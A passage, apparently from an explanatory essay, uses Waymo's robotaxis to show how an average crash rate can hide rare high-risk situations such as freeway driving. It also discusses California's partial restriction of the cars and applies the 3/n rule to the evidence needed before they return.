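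An average can hide such a weakness. Suppose a situation makes up 0.1% of the miles, and the cars crash 100 times as often there as elsewhere. This raises total crashes by only about 10%, so a record of 82% fewer crashes would become 80% fewer. Freeways may also make up few of the miles. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 areas, and that passengers in California have had freeway rides only since November 2025.

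The public still has good reason to care about the average crash rate. Waymo's figures imply that its cars would have 18 crashes with injuries where comparable human drivers would have 100. A regulator who banned the cars everywhere until someone proved them safe in all situations would be accepting the other 82 crashes in the meantime, and no one is close to such a proof for a car that steers by camera. But the average doesn't reliably predict safety on a road, in a city or with a software version that contributed little data to it, and one bad update can affect a whole fleet at once. Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

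California's response fits both arguments. The state let Waymo's cars stay on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, but removed them from the roads where they had shown a particular fault, much as a designer might leave difficult starting states out of $X_0$. Before the cars can return to those roads, Waymo has to show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. By the $3/n$ rule, showing with 95% confidence that they mishandle fewer than one closure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 representative closures without a mistake.
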